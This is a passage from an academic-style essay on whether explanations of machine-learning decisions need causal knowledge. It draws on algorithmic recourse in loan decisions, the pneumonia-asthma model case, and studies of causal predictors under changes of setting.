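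If the lender ignores the domain, it can also advise too small a change. Suppose the lender in Plečko and colleagues' example, which looks at the gap between income and expenditure, requires a gap of 30,000. A woman who earns 60,000 and spends 35,000 is 5,000 short, so the lender tells her to earn 5,000 more. If she spends 40 per cent of the raise, she will still be 2,000 short. Karimi and colleagues prove that copying a counterfactual guarantees approval, in general, only if the inputs a person changes have no effect on the other inputs.

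Even the correct advice about the raise can mislead our applicant. Beckers points out that someone told that an income of 85,000 would be enough may conclude that her savings no longer matter, and spend some of them. If she earned 85,000 but still had only 25,000 in savings, her score would be 210,000, and the lender would refuse her again. Beckers therefore wants explanations to mention what a person must leave alone. Leaving her savings alone is different from holding them at 25,000, because to do that after a raise she would have to spend the extra 3,000 she would otherwise save, which is itself an intervention. The lender could write, "An income of 85,000 would have been enough, as long as you kept saving as you do now."

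To give this advice, the lender has to know how income affects savings, but it still doesn't need to know why anyone repays a loan.

### Approval without improvement

Suppose that instead of getting a raise, the applicant borrows 5,000 from her brother and puts it in her savings account. Her savings are now 30,000, her score is 225,000, and the lender approves her. But savings have no effect on repayment in the example, so she is no more likely to repay than before. In real life she might be less likely to, because she now owes her brother money as well.

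König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance from improvement. Acceptance means that the model's decision changes in the person's favour. Improvement means that what the model is supposed to predict changes for the better. Either can happen without the other. We can illustrate this with the earlier figures, in which the chance of repayment rises from 80 per cent at an income of 75,000 to 85 per cent at 85,000.

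| What she does | Score | Lender's decision | Chance that she would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200,000 | Refusal | 80% |
| Borrows 5,000 and adds it to her savings | 225,000 | Approval | 80% |
| Gets a raise of 10,000 and saves as usual | 225,000 | Approval | 85% |
| Gets a raise of 10,000 and spends all of it | 210,000 | Refusal | 85% |

König and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model, based partly on symptoms, to decide which visitors may enter without a Covid test. Cough drops may get a visitor in without lowering his risk of infection, whereas a vaccination does lower it. An ordinary counterfactual explanation can recommend either, because it doesn't account for infection itself. The causal method of Karimi and colleagues has the same limitation, since it covers only how the inputs affect each other and the model's output. Shmueli and colleagues likewise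 warn that predictive models may lead people to make changes that have no causal effect on the outcome.

König and colleagues give a reason for our applicant to care about improving her chances of repaying, even if she can get the loan without doing so. Advice that leads to approval without this improvement puts the lender in an awkward position. If the lender promises to approve people who follow the advice, it commits itself to approving people who are no more likely to repay than before. If it doesn't promise, people may make the effort to follow the advice and then find that the lender has changed its model.

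The population where half the applicants earn 75,000 and half earn 95,000 shows why the lender might change it. At first the lender approves only the high earners, and 90 per cent of them repay. If every low earner borrows 5,000 from a relative, the lender approves them too, and repayment among approved borrowers falls to 85 per cent. The lender's new records will show that people with savings of 30,000 repay only 80 per cent of the time. If the lender fits a new model to these records, it may refuse such applicants next year. A raise is safer for both sides because income affects repayment. König and colleagues prove that an ideal predictive model stays accurate when people act only on causes of the outcome, provided there are no hidden common causes and the new cases resemble ones in the original data.

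Their own method therefore looks for the cheapest action a that makes the following probability high enough:

γ(a) = P(she would repay | do(a), her details before acting)

If the lender sets the target at 85 per cent, a raise of 10,000 meets it, and no amount of borrowing from relatives does.

The method doesn't require the lender's present model to accept people who improve. König and colleagues think it would be wrong to withhold a good option from someone just because the model can't recognise it, as in the last row of the table. They would rather change how the lender assesses people who have acted on its advice. If its forecasts for these people are right on average, we can work out a minimum chance of acceptance. Suppose the lender accepts anyone whose forecast is above t, and let η be the probability that a person is accepted after acting. Forecasts can't be higher than 1 for those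 the lender accepts, or higher than t for those it refuses, so the average forecast γ is at most η + (1 − η) × t. Rearranging this gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90 per cent, which is a useful guarantee. A strict lender can guarantee much less. With γ at 0.85 and t at 0.8, the minimum is only 25 per cent.

König and colleagues compared the three kinds of advice on four simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people each. In the three datasets where people could change the model's output without changing the outcome, counterfactual explanations and the method of Karimi and colleagues produced almost no improvement. One of these datasets concerned programmers, whose skill the model predicted partly from their activity on GitHub, a site where they share code. Both methods recommended only that unsuccessful job applicants polish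 their GitHub profiles, for instance by submitting more code changes. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience.

People who followed the improvement-focused advice also did well when the researchers replaced the model with others that were about equally accurate on the same data. The new models mostly rejected those who had followed either of the other kinds of advice. The main disadvantage of the improvement-focused advice was the effort it required, since getting a degree is much harder than editing a profile. The experiments also assumed that the adviser knew the true causal relations, so they don't show how well the method would work for an ordinary employer without that knowledge.

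An applicant may still prefer the easy route, because she needs the loan now and her brother may be happy to help. König and colleagues say that such tactics may be justified against a model that does something morally questionable. They also don't think that advice about improvement is enough for someone who wants to challenge a decision. If a model rates a man a high Covid risk because of his country of origin, he needs to know the reason even though he can't change it.

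### Hidden assumptions in the advice

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine advice of this kind more generally. They consider counterfactual explanations together with the lists of principal reasons that US credit laws require, because both pick out a few inputs and leave out the rest. They find four assumptions behind the idea that such explanations are useful:

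- **Each change in an input corresponds to a clear action.** "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or finding another job.
- **The training data show how to compare changes in different inputs.** A search may treat 10,000 of income as equivalent to 3,000 of savings because both are typical differences between applicants. But a nurse on a fixed pay scale may find it far easier to save the 3,000.
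- **The decision has no connection with the rest of the person's life.** Someone who empties her pension fund to increase her savings may get the loan and regret it when she retires.
- **The model is stable and simple in certain ways.** It must not change before she applies again. Going further in the recommended direction must never hurt her. And the only possible outcomes must be yes and no, although in practice a lender may say yes at a painful rate of interest.

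Part of the trouble with the first assumption is timing. Suppose a person could qualify for credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for another six months. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well stay in her job without the extra work. If she needs the money now and can immediately move to a better-paid job, income seems the right thing to mention. But a new job would also reset her length of employment, and the lender might refuse her for that reason. If she stays and waits for a raise, her income and length of employment both increase, so she needs less than the extra $5,000 given in the explanation.

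Wachter and colleagues had already suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that a counterfactual describes a realistic situation. Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all such connections in advance. They also point out that to give a person advice that suits her, the lender has to find out more about her life, which intrudes on her privacy even though the advice is meant to support her autonomy.

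The applicant can also supply the missing knowledge herself. She probably knows how much of a raise she would save. If the lender tells her that each extra 1,000 of income adds 1,000 to her score and each extra 1,000 of savings adds 5,000, she can work out that a raise of 10,000 would be enough.

This exposes a gap in the argument from action. Its third step is that somebody needs causal knowledge of the domain, but its conclusion is that the explanation must draw on that knowledge. If the applicant already has it, an explanation of the model alone is enough to guide her. Beckers could reply that many people will lack it, which is especially plausible where improvement is concerned. A person can know her own saving habits well without knowing whether savings make borrowers more likely to repay.

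Lenders also have a commercial reason to be less open. Barocas and colleagues note that a company that gives people many explanations, or lets them try out changes, may eventually reveal its whole model.

### When the causal model is unknown

A lender might object that it doesn't know the causal structure of its customers' lives either. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) begin *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* with a result that seems to strengthen this objection. They prove that if an action affects other inputs, nobody can in general guarantee that it will work unless they know the true structural equations. Even unlimited data and randomised experiments may not be enough.

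A variation on the lending example shows why. Suppose that at every level of income, half of people save exactly 30 per cent of it and the other half save 5,000 more. A man who earns 75,000 and has 27,500 in savings is in the thriftier half, and his score is 212,500. Would a raise to 80,000 be enough?

- If thrifty people stay thrifty after a raise, he will have 29,000 in savings and a score of exactly 225,000.
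- If a raise makes thrifty people relax and prompts the others to start saving, the two halves swap places. He will then have 24,000 in savings and a score of only 200,000.

The lender could not learn which of these is true from an experiment that assigned incomes at random. In both cases, half the people with an income of 80,000 would have 29,000 in savings and half would have 24,000.

The lender can still advise people on recourse. Because recourse concerns the future, the lender can follow the same people before and after a raise to see whether thrifty people stay thrifty, as long as nothing else changes in the meantime. It can also allow a margin for error. With an income of 90,000, even someone who saves only 30 per cent would have 27,000 in savings and a score of 225,000. The lender can safely recommend 90,000 without knowing which story is true, though the man may then have to earn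 10,000 more than he needs.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues develop two methods along these lines for a lender that knows the causal diagram but not the equations. The first considers many equations that fit the data and recommends an action that works on average across them, with a safety margin. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates how an action would turn out on average for people who match the applicant in the characteristics that the action doesn't affect. For example, a raise doesn't change an applicant's age, so the method can compare him with people of his own age, but it can't restrict the comparison to people with his present savings, which a raise could change.

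They tested the methods on simulated loan applications with seven variables, including education, income, savings and the size of the loan. For comparison, they also fitted a single set of equations and treated it as the truth. The percentages show how often the recommended action would really have led to an approval. The last column gives the average effort needed to follow the advice under the logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

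| How the lender deals with the unknown equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits one set of straight-line equations | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Fits one set of curved equations | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Averages over many possible equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Averages over similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

With the true equations, the advice for the logistic regression would have required an average effort of 15.8. Methods that used a single set of equations gave advice that seemed to require slightly less effort than this best available advice, but most of it failed. Advice from the two cautious methods required more effort and nearly always worked.

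Both methods depend on having the right causal diagram. They assume that the lender knows which variables affect which and that there are no hidden common causes. The researchers built their simulation to satisfy these assumptions, and they measured only acceptance. To give advice about improvement, the lender would have to extend the diagram to repayment, and König and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams are rarely available in practice.

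König and colleagues conclude that "guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible". Taken literally, this is true, but the knowledge needed is sometimes trivial. The applicant who borrows from her brother needs to know only that money in her account will appear on her form, which doesn't require a diagram of the domain.

A lender that lacks even a diagram can still be honest and helpful. It knows its own model, so it can tell the applicant how it would score any form she might submit, and it can say clearly where its knowledge ends. For example:

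"You would have passed with an income of 75,000 and savings of 30,000. We don't know how a change in your income would affect your savings, or whether larger savings would make it easier for you to repay. We will use the same rule for applications we receive before 31 March."

The last sentence includes a date because König and colleagues, following earlier writers, say that advice should either remain valid indefinitely or come with a clear expiry date. If the lender knows the diagram and can estimate a probability, they recommend that it also state the probability and the group of people it applies to. The lender should not write "Build up your savings to become a safer borrower" unless it has evidence that building up savings has that effect.

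### What people infer about the world

Even a carefully worded letter may mislead people. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether reading a counterfactual about a model leads people to form beliefs about causes in the world.

They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to imagine that a friend called Tom wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some plausibly affect salary, such as having an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse, or to have nothing to do with it, such as owning an office plant. Tešić and Hahn divided the participants at random into three groups:

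- 30 people read nothing about AI.
- 31 people read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- 32 people read the same prediction and also a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, the participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected people with it to have higher salaries, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more. Tešić and Hahn used the recommendations as a measure of causal belief. (They also asked people how confident they were in their expectations.)

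People who read the counterfactuals recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups. The prediction on its own made no significant difference to the recommendations. It did raise people's expectations that the factors would go with higher salaries, but adding the counterfactuals didn't raise those expectations significantly further. So the participants do not seem to have recommended office plants more strongly just because they thought plants predicted salary better. The groups' recommendations did not differ significantly for a degree or for the sector Tom worked in, perhaps because most people already thought these affect salary.

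The effect was fairly small, and Tešić and Hahn thought their first experiment had too few participants to measure it well. They repeated it with 271 new participants and warned half of them in a note that something correlated with salary doesn't necessarily cause it. For those who read counterfactuals, the note also said that the explanations were about correlations the system had found. Counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations when participants didn't get the note. When they did, the recommendations were significantly weaker and no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

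This is good evidence that counterfactuals about a model can affect what people are willing to do, and the repetition makes it stronger. It is less clear that the participants changed their minds about causes. Someone may recommend an office plant because a researcher just showed her a sentence that seems to favour plants, and a warning from the same researcher may remove that impression just as easily. The salary figures were also imaginary, so nobody had to spend money on the advice.

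The note also seems to have lowered people's recommendations for almost every factor, whether or not the factor was a plausible cause. This suggests that it made them more cautious in general without teaching them which actions would work. A lender could write a more informative warning by distinguishing what affects its score from what affects repayment: "Your savings affected our score. We have not tested whether they affect repayment."

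Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to have at least as large an effect in subjects that people know less about. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) compared a familiar subject, drinking and driving, with an unfamiliar one, chemical safety. They studied how well people understand a program, not what they believe about causes. People made more accurate judgements about the familiar subject when the program was right, but about the unfamiliar one when it was wrong. What people already believe about a subject evidently affects how they use an explanation, and it doesn't always help.

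Greta Warren, Ruth Byrne and Mark Keane (2023) also used drinking and driving to compare counterfactual with causal explanations. Their participants saw a program judge whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk less. Others read matching causal explanations, for example that he was over the limit because he had drunk a lot. The two kinds helped people about equally to predict the program's judgements, but people who read the counterfactuals reported more satisfaction with the program and more trust in it.

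Celar and Byrne found that counterfactuals affected people's decisions as well as pleasing them. When participants had to decide for themselves whether someone could drive, their decisions matched the program's recommendations more closely if they had been given counterfactuals rather than causal explanations. That is an advantage if the program is right about who can drive safely. If the lender's counterfactuals have a similar effect, they will lead applicants to do what its model rewards, including moving borrowed money into their savings accounts.

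A lender can't find out whether applicants understand its explanation by asking if they are satisfied with it. People often think they understand something until they have to explain it. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, participants rated their understanding of zips and helicopters lower after trying to explain how they work. The lender would learn more by asking an applicant who has read its letter whether borrowing 5,000 from her brother would get her the loan, and whether it would make her more likely to repay the loan.

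## Deciding whether to rely on a model

Before a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans, or a hospital uses one to decide whom to admit, somebody has to decide whether the model is fit for the job. A second argument for causal knowledge of the domain concerns this decision. A model's accuracy on past cases shows that its predictors worked under the conditions that produced the records, but those conditions may change, and using the model may itself change them. According to the argument, only someone who knows why a predictor correlates with the outcome can tell whether the correlation will last, or whether acting on the prediction will hurt people.

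### The pneumonia case

The usual example is the model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients if they also had asthma. As *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts, a large research project in the mid-1990s compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. This would save money and could also be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

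Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, if we pick at random one patient who died and one who survived, there is an 86 per cent chance that the network predicted a higher risk for the one who died, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and the asthma pattern appeared among them. The pattern arose because asthmatics usually received intensive care, so a hospital that relied on the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that had kept them alive. In the talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

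The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, since they were trained on the same kind of data. The researchers could have dealt with this by removing asthma as an input or leaving asthmatics out of the training data. They were more worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk without anyone knowing. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

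Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to records from the project covering 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They used a method that draws a separate risk curve for each of 46 inputs and adds the results, along with terms for a few pairs of inputs. The method was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and several others, and people could inspect every curve. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. According to the abstract of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s team had missed the pattern for chest pain because the old system had not produced a rule about it.

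### What exposed the error

The asthma rule described the model. A reader would find it alarming only if she knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which is causal knowledge of the domain, and that the hospital would use the model to decide on treatment. To explain the pattern, she also needed to know how doctors had been treating asthmatics.

A bare list of key predictors would probably not have been enough, because a doctor who saw "asthma" on it would have expected asthma to matter. But if the list had also given the direction of each influence, she would have learned as much from it as from the rule. Neither the rule nor such a list contains a causal story. Caruana and colleagues say that their models rest on correlation and that human experts have to infer the causes. As with Beckers's argument from action, the reader may already have the causal knowledge that the explanation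 leaves out.

However, this way of finding errors depends on the explanation being surprising. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research group on causality in healthcare, describes a model that flags a patient for sepsis mainly because of low blood pressure. A clinician may conclude that sepsis made the pressure drop, which is plausible, but the explanation only shows that the model used blood pressure. In another example, a model correctly classifies a brain scan as showing a tumour, but based on the patient's eyeball. Anyone can see that something is wrong in that case, but doctors may all miss a spurious pattern that fits what they expect.

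Repairing the model also takes causal knowledge. If the hospital sets the contribution of asthma to zero, the model gives asthmatics the same risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if the hospital then sends them home. Experts can redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk, but they have to decide by how much. If nearly all the asthmatics in the records had intensive care, the records contain little evidence of what happens to asthmatics without it. Removing the asthma input and retraining the model may not work either. Caruana and colleagues warn that this can change the other curves, so the curve for wheezing, another of the 46 inputs, might pick up some of the misleading pattern.

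### Causability

Andreas Holzinger has long argued that doctors need more than accurate predictions. In *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) say that medical experts must be able to retrace a machine's decision when they want to. They add that decision support requires an understanding of the "causality of learned representations". Holzinger and others later introduced causability, which measures how well an explanation helps a human expert reach a given level of causal understanding. Chou and colleagues describe causability as a property of human intelligence and explainability as a property of artificial intelligence.

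On this definition, the same explanation can have high causability for one person and low causability for another. A lung specialist learned a great deal from the asthma rule, but the hospital's accountant might have learned only that asthmatics cost little to treat. This definition seems right, and it explains how one line could be enough.

But the definition doesn't specify what the expert must understand. A doctor who learns that the asthma entry lowered a patient's predicted risk has some causal understanding of the model, even if she has no idea why asthmatics survived. To protect patients, somebody must know why they survived. It is therefore reasonable to require that someone at the hospital understand this before the model guides treatment, but it doesn't follow that every explanation of an output must provide it.

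### Do causes travel better?

Some researchers hope to make models more dependable by building them from causes. They think of a domain as a collection of separate mechanisms, some of which change from one setting to another while others stay the same. If the mechanism that produces an outcome Y from its direct causes C stays the same, then

P(Y | C) in the new setting = P(Y | C) in the old setting

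even if the causes themselves have become more or less common. This is the invariance argument.

For example, suppose our lender opens a branch in a town where half the people earn 75,000 and half earn 95,000, as before, but a local scheme has topped up everyone's savings to 31,000. The rule "approve savings of 28,000 or more" now selects everyone, so the repayment rate among approved borrowers falls from 90 to 85 per cent. The rate stays at 90 per cent under the rule "approve incomes of 85,000 or more".

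Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the guarantee behind the argument. A model that correctly uses all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error if the new setting can differ from the old one through interventions of any size on the inputs. But the worst case may never happen, and another model may do much better if the setting changes only a little. The guarantee fails if the model leaves out a direct cause or if the mechanism linking the causes to the outcome changes.

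In the pneumonia case, asthma may well have been a cause of survival in those hospitals by the interventionist definition, because it led doctors to send patients to intensive care. A model built only from causes could therefore have included asthma, and it would then have made the same mistake. Treatment was not among the 46 inputs, so a change in treatment would have changed the relation between asthma and death. Besides knowing that a predictor is a cause, one has to know the steps through which it works and whether the hospital is about to change any of them.

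### A test on 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt also tested how well causal inputs predict outcomes in practice. They chose 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, with data from more than one setting for each. To predict income, for instance, they trained models on people from parts of the United States outside New England and tested them on people from New England.

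They sorted the inputs using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called an input causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. A broader group, "arguably causal", added inputs whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or may run in both directions. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 inputs were causal, including education and having smoked in the past, and the broader group had 17. Another 6, such as high blood pressure, were more likely to be effects of diabetes.

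In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were the most accurate in both the old and the new settings, within the margin of error. Models restricted to causal inputs did not hold up better when the setting changed, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the more common outcome every time. Five tasks had inputs that were likely effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new setting. Methods designed to find stable causal relations did no better than ordinary methods that used a broader set of inputs.

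Nastl and Hardt checked whether mislabeling a few inputs could have produced these results. They removed causal inputs one at a time, and for each task they also tried 500 random selections of inputs. The results held except in one task, predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where models did better in the new setting without the input for the skill that the question tested. This exception doesn't support the invariance argument, because the skill surely affects whether a student gets the answer right.

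The comparison put the causal models at a disadvantage. In two hospital tasks, they had 5 inputs while the other models had 7,491. The invariance argument requires all the direct causes, and such a cautious selection must have left many out. Nastl and Hardt accept this, and say their findings don't contradict the theory but suggest that data like these seldom meet its assumptions. The findings still give a lender little reason to expect that deleting every input that isn't clearly a cause will make its model more robust.

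Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the inputs labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income task, had some of the least stable relations with the outcome. Either the labels were wrong or hidden common causes affected these relations. Many of the other inputs had stable relations, so it makes sense that using them helped.

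They also simulated a case in which causal inputs win. With one input of each kind, their equation is

y = a × x + s × b × r + noise

where x is the causal input, r is the other input, and s is 1 in the training data. To see what happens, let a and b be 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. These are the average squared errors:

| Value of s in the new setting | Model that uses x and r | Model that uses x only |
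|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The model that uses only x predicts better if the relation with r loses more than half its strength. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal inputs gave better predictions only after a large change. But x and r differ in the equation only in their stability, so r could also be a cause whose effect varies. The simulation shows the benefit of leaving out unstable inputs, but the researcher still has to find out which inputs are unstable.

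Later results are mixed. *When Shift Happens* (2025) found in simulations that ordinary methods generally did better than methods designed for changes of setting, though no method was best in every case. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports high accuracy for a model that used only direct causes and was trained on patients aged up to 75, then tested on older ones. The paper notes that other variables may contain extra information.

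*CAFE* (2026) describes a program that builds new inputs from existing ones using a rough causal diagram. When the researchers changed the data but left the causal mechanisms intact, the program lost only about a quarter to a third as much performance as the best correlation-based rivals. On US census data, it kept 91 to 95 per cent of its performance when the data changed from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. This is encouraging, but *CAFE* uses causal knowledge as a guide and does not discard every input that isn't a cause.

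A lender or hospital in a new place can often collect a few local cases before it relies on a model. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how much causal knowledge helps in this situation. In their example, doctors want to predict skin cancer in a population whose range of skin tones differs from that in their old records. The doctors know which variables are causes and which are symptoms. They also know that one symptom will look different in the new population, but they don't know whether another will. They can use the plentiful old records to fit one model to the causes alone and another to the causes plus the uncertain symptom, then use the new cases to choose between the two models.

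Kostin and colleagues prove that, for models that add up weighted inputs, the number of new cases needed for this choice is inversely proportional to the difference between the models' errors. If the difference is half as large, the doctors need about twice as many cases. With too few cases, no method can reliably pick the better model. Large changes of setting tend to produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge is most useful when the setting has changed a lot.

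### Is tested performance enough?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors often work without the understanding that people demand of AI. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) quotes his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although how it works remains uncertain. London adds that doctors who relied on a theory of why a treatment should work have sometimes harmed their patients, and that randomised trials are a better guide. He concludes that we should choose algorithms for their tested performance, whether or not we understand them thoroughly.

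Buijsman replies that a treatment is different from the decision to use it. A doctor who prescribes lithium can still give her reason, which may be that it worked in trials on similar patients. Since an algorithm may support or replace her judgement, we can ask for the reasons behind its output too. He also thinks London's cases of harm count against London's own argument, because they show how much it matters whether a decision rests on good reasons.

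A more basic limitation of London's examples is that aspirin and the pneumonia networks were tested for different things. A trial of aspirin shows that taking it relieves pain, which is causal knowledge of an intervention's effect, even though doctors lacked the mechanism. The pneumonia networks were tested for how well they predicted deaths under existing care, and nobody had tested what would happen if a hospital acted on their predictions. The comparison with aspirin therefore supports testing the effects of using a model, and accurate predictions on old records can't replace that test.

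Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma agree with London, but for a different reason. They argue that we can justifiably trust an algorithm because it is reliable, even if we can't see how it works. They also doubt that explanations could make it transparent, because we would need to understand the tool that produced the explanation, and perhaps a further tool to explain that one. Buijsman denies that this must continue indefinitely. For instance, a counterfactual explanation can be correct about which change would alter the output even if the rest of the model stays opaque.

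A process is reliable only under certain conditions. The pneumonia networks were fairly reliable for patients who received the usual care, but they would have become unreliable for asthmatics once a hospital began sending those patients home. To find out where a model can be trusted, we have to test it under the conditions we expect, or know enough about the domain to predict how it will behave under them.

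Scott Robbins offers another argument against requiring explanations. He says that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could write the rules down and do without machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often recognise a good or bad reason without being able to formulate a complete set of rules. The pneumonia doctors, for example, could spot a dangerous rule but could not have written a formula that predicted deaths as well as the network did.

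### Forecasts and effects

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate decisions that need only a prediction from decisions that need causal knowledge. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues illustrated the difference with rain in 2015. A forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because the umbrella won't affect the weather. But someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

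We can put this more exactly. Let x be what we know about a case, a an action, y an outcome, and u(a, y) how good it is to have taken that action when that outcome occurs. The best action is the one with the highest value of

Σ P(y | x, do(a)) × u(a, y)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. If the action has no effect on the outcome, P(y | x, do(a)) is simply P(y | x), which an ordinary predictive model estimates. Otherwise, we need the effect of the action.

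One model can be right for one of these purposes and dangerous for the other. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial use, but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer that wants to estimate how many patients will die under current care should keep the asthma pattern. A hospital that is deciding whom to admit has a different problem, as these invented figures show:

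| Patient | Risk of death at home | Risk of death if admitted | Deaths prevented per 100 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has asthma, and would go to intensive care | 25% | 8% | 17 |
| Very frail | 32% | 30% | 2 |
| Young and otherwise healthy | 1% | 1% | 0 |

Suppose the hospital has records only of patients it admitted. A model trained on them can forecast the risks in the third column perfectly. If the hospital admits everyone whose forecast is above 10 per cent, it will admit frail patients and send asthmatics home. Even a perfect forecast of the risk at home would rank the frail patient first, though admission would help the asthmatic far more. The hospital needs to know the effect of admission, which is in the last column.

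This removes most of the apparent conflict between the pneumonia case and Nastl and Hardt's results. Their tests covered forecasts but not decisions that changed the outcomes. They also say that causal methods may help predict pneumonia deaths outside hospital.

Even a model used only for forecasting can go wrong when conditions change. In the pneumonia records, 91 per cent of patients have a heart rate of zero because staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If the hospital installed a new computer system that recorded a normal rate as 70, the model would receive a value absent from its training data, and the insurer's forecasts might become less accurate. Anticipating this requires causal knowledge of how heart rates get into the records, though not of pneumonia.

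A forecast can also change what it forecasts. If doctors see a low risk score for an asthmatic and watch her less closely, her risk goes up, although nobody meant to use the score to decide on treatment. A lender deciding whether to lend at a fixed rate of interest mainly needs to forecast who would repay, but to decide what rate to charge, it needs to know how the rate would affect repayment.

### What a trial can establish

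The hospital could also run a trial, randomly assigning patients to doctors who use the model or doctors who don't, and compare the death rates. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference would be good evidence of the effect of using the model. The hospital wouldn't need a causal diagram for this, or need to know why asthmatics had been surviving. So the claim that *only* someone with causal knowledge of the domain can judge a model is too strong.

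But an overall result can hide serious harm to one group of patients. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients have asthma, and that using the model causes 17 extra deaths per 100 patients with asthma but prevents one death per 100 other patients. For every 100 patients overall, that is 0.85 extra deaths and 0.95 deaths prevented, a net reduction of 0.1. A trial with a few thousand patients could not distinguish this from no difference. The hospital might adopt the model because it saves money and seems to do no harm, even though eight or nine more patients with asthma would die for every 1,000 patients overall.

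Researchers would notice this if they compared results for asthmatics separately. A doctor who knows about asthma would tell them to do so before the trial began, and would probably object to the trial. Without that advice, they could check a group for each of the 46 inputs, but some groups would look worse by chance, and patients would have died before the researchers learned what doctors already knew.

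A trial in one place also doesn't show what will happen in another. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seem to have improved children's results in Tennessee, but much less in California. Similarly, a model that saves lives in a hospital with plenty of intensive-care beds may not do so in one with none to spare. The second hospital can run its own trial, or find out what made the model useful at the first hospital.

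Our lender could run a trial more easily than a hospital could. It could approve a random sample of applicants who scored just under 225,000 and see how many repay. It would then learn whether its cut-off is too high without learning why people repay. But it wouldn't know whether the same cut-off would work in a recession.

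## What the person affected is owed

The applicant has no say in how the lender tests its model. Her options after she gets the lender's letter depend partly on what the lender has to put in it. So far, the question of whether explanations must be causal has mostly been about what counts as an explanation, but it can also be about what the lender has a duty to provide. These two questions can have different answers. Someone who agrees with Buijsman that arithmetic can explain a score without citing causes may still hold that the lender owes the applicant information about how to get a loan. It is also possible to think that all explanations of events are causal and that the lender doesn't owe her one.

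In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen complain that researchers have paid much more attention to what explanations are than to why anyone should have a right to one. The reason for such a right depends on what people want explanations for.

| What the applicant wants to do | What would help her | Would a true list of key predictors be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the refusal | At least one cause of the output | Yes, if the listed inputs really affected it |
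| Show that the lender made a mistake | The entries that counted, and the rule | Often, because she can check the entries |
| Show that the rule is unfair | The lender's reasons for using those inputs | No |
| Plan her life | How changes would affect the decision, preferably before she applies | Only if it also gives directions and sizes |
| Be treated with respect | The lender's actual reasons, from someone who can answer for them | No |

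### Autonomy

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, bases a demand for explanation on people's need to plan. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that she can't grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes.
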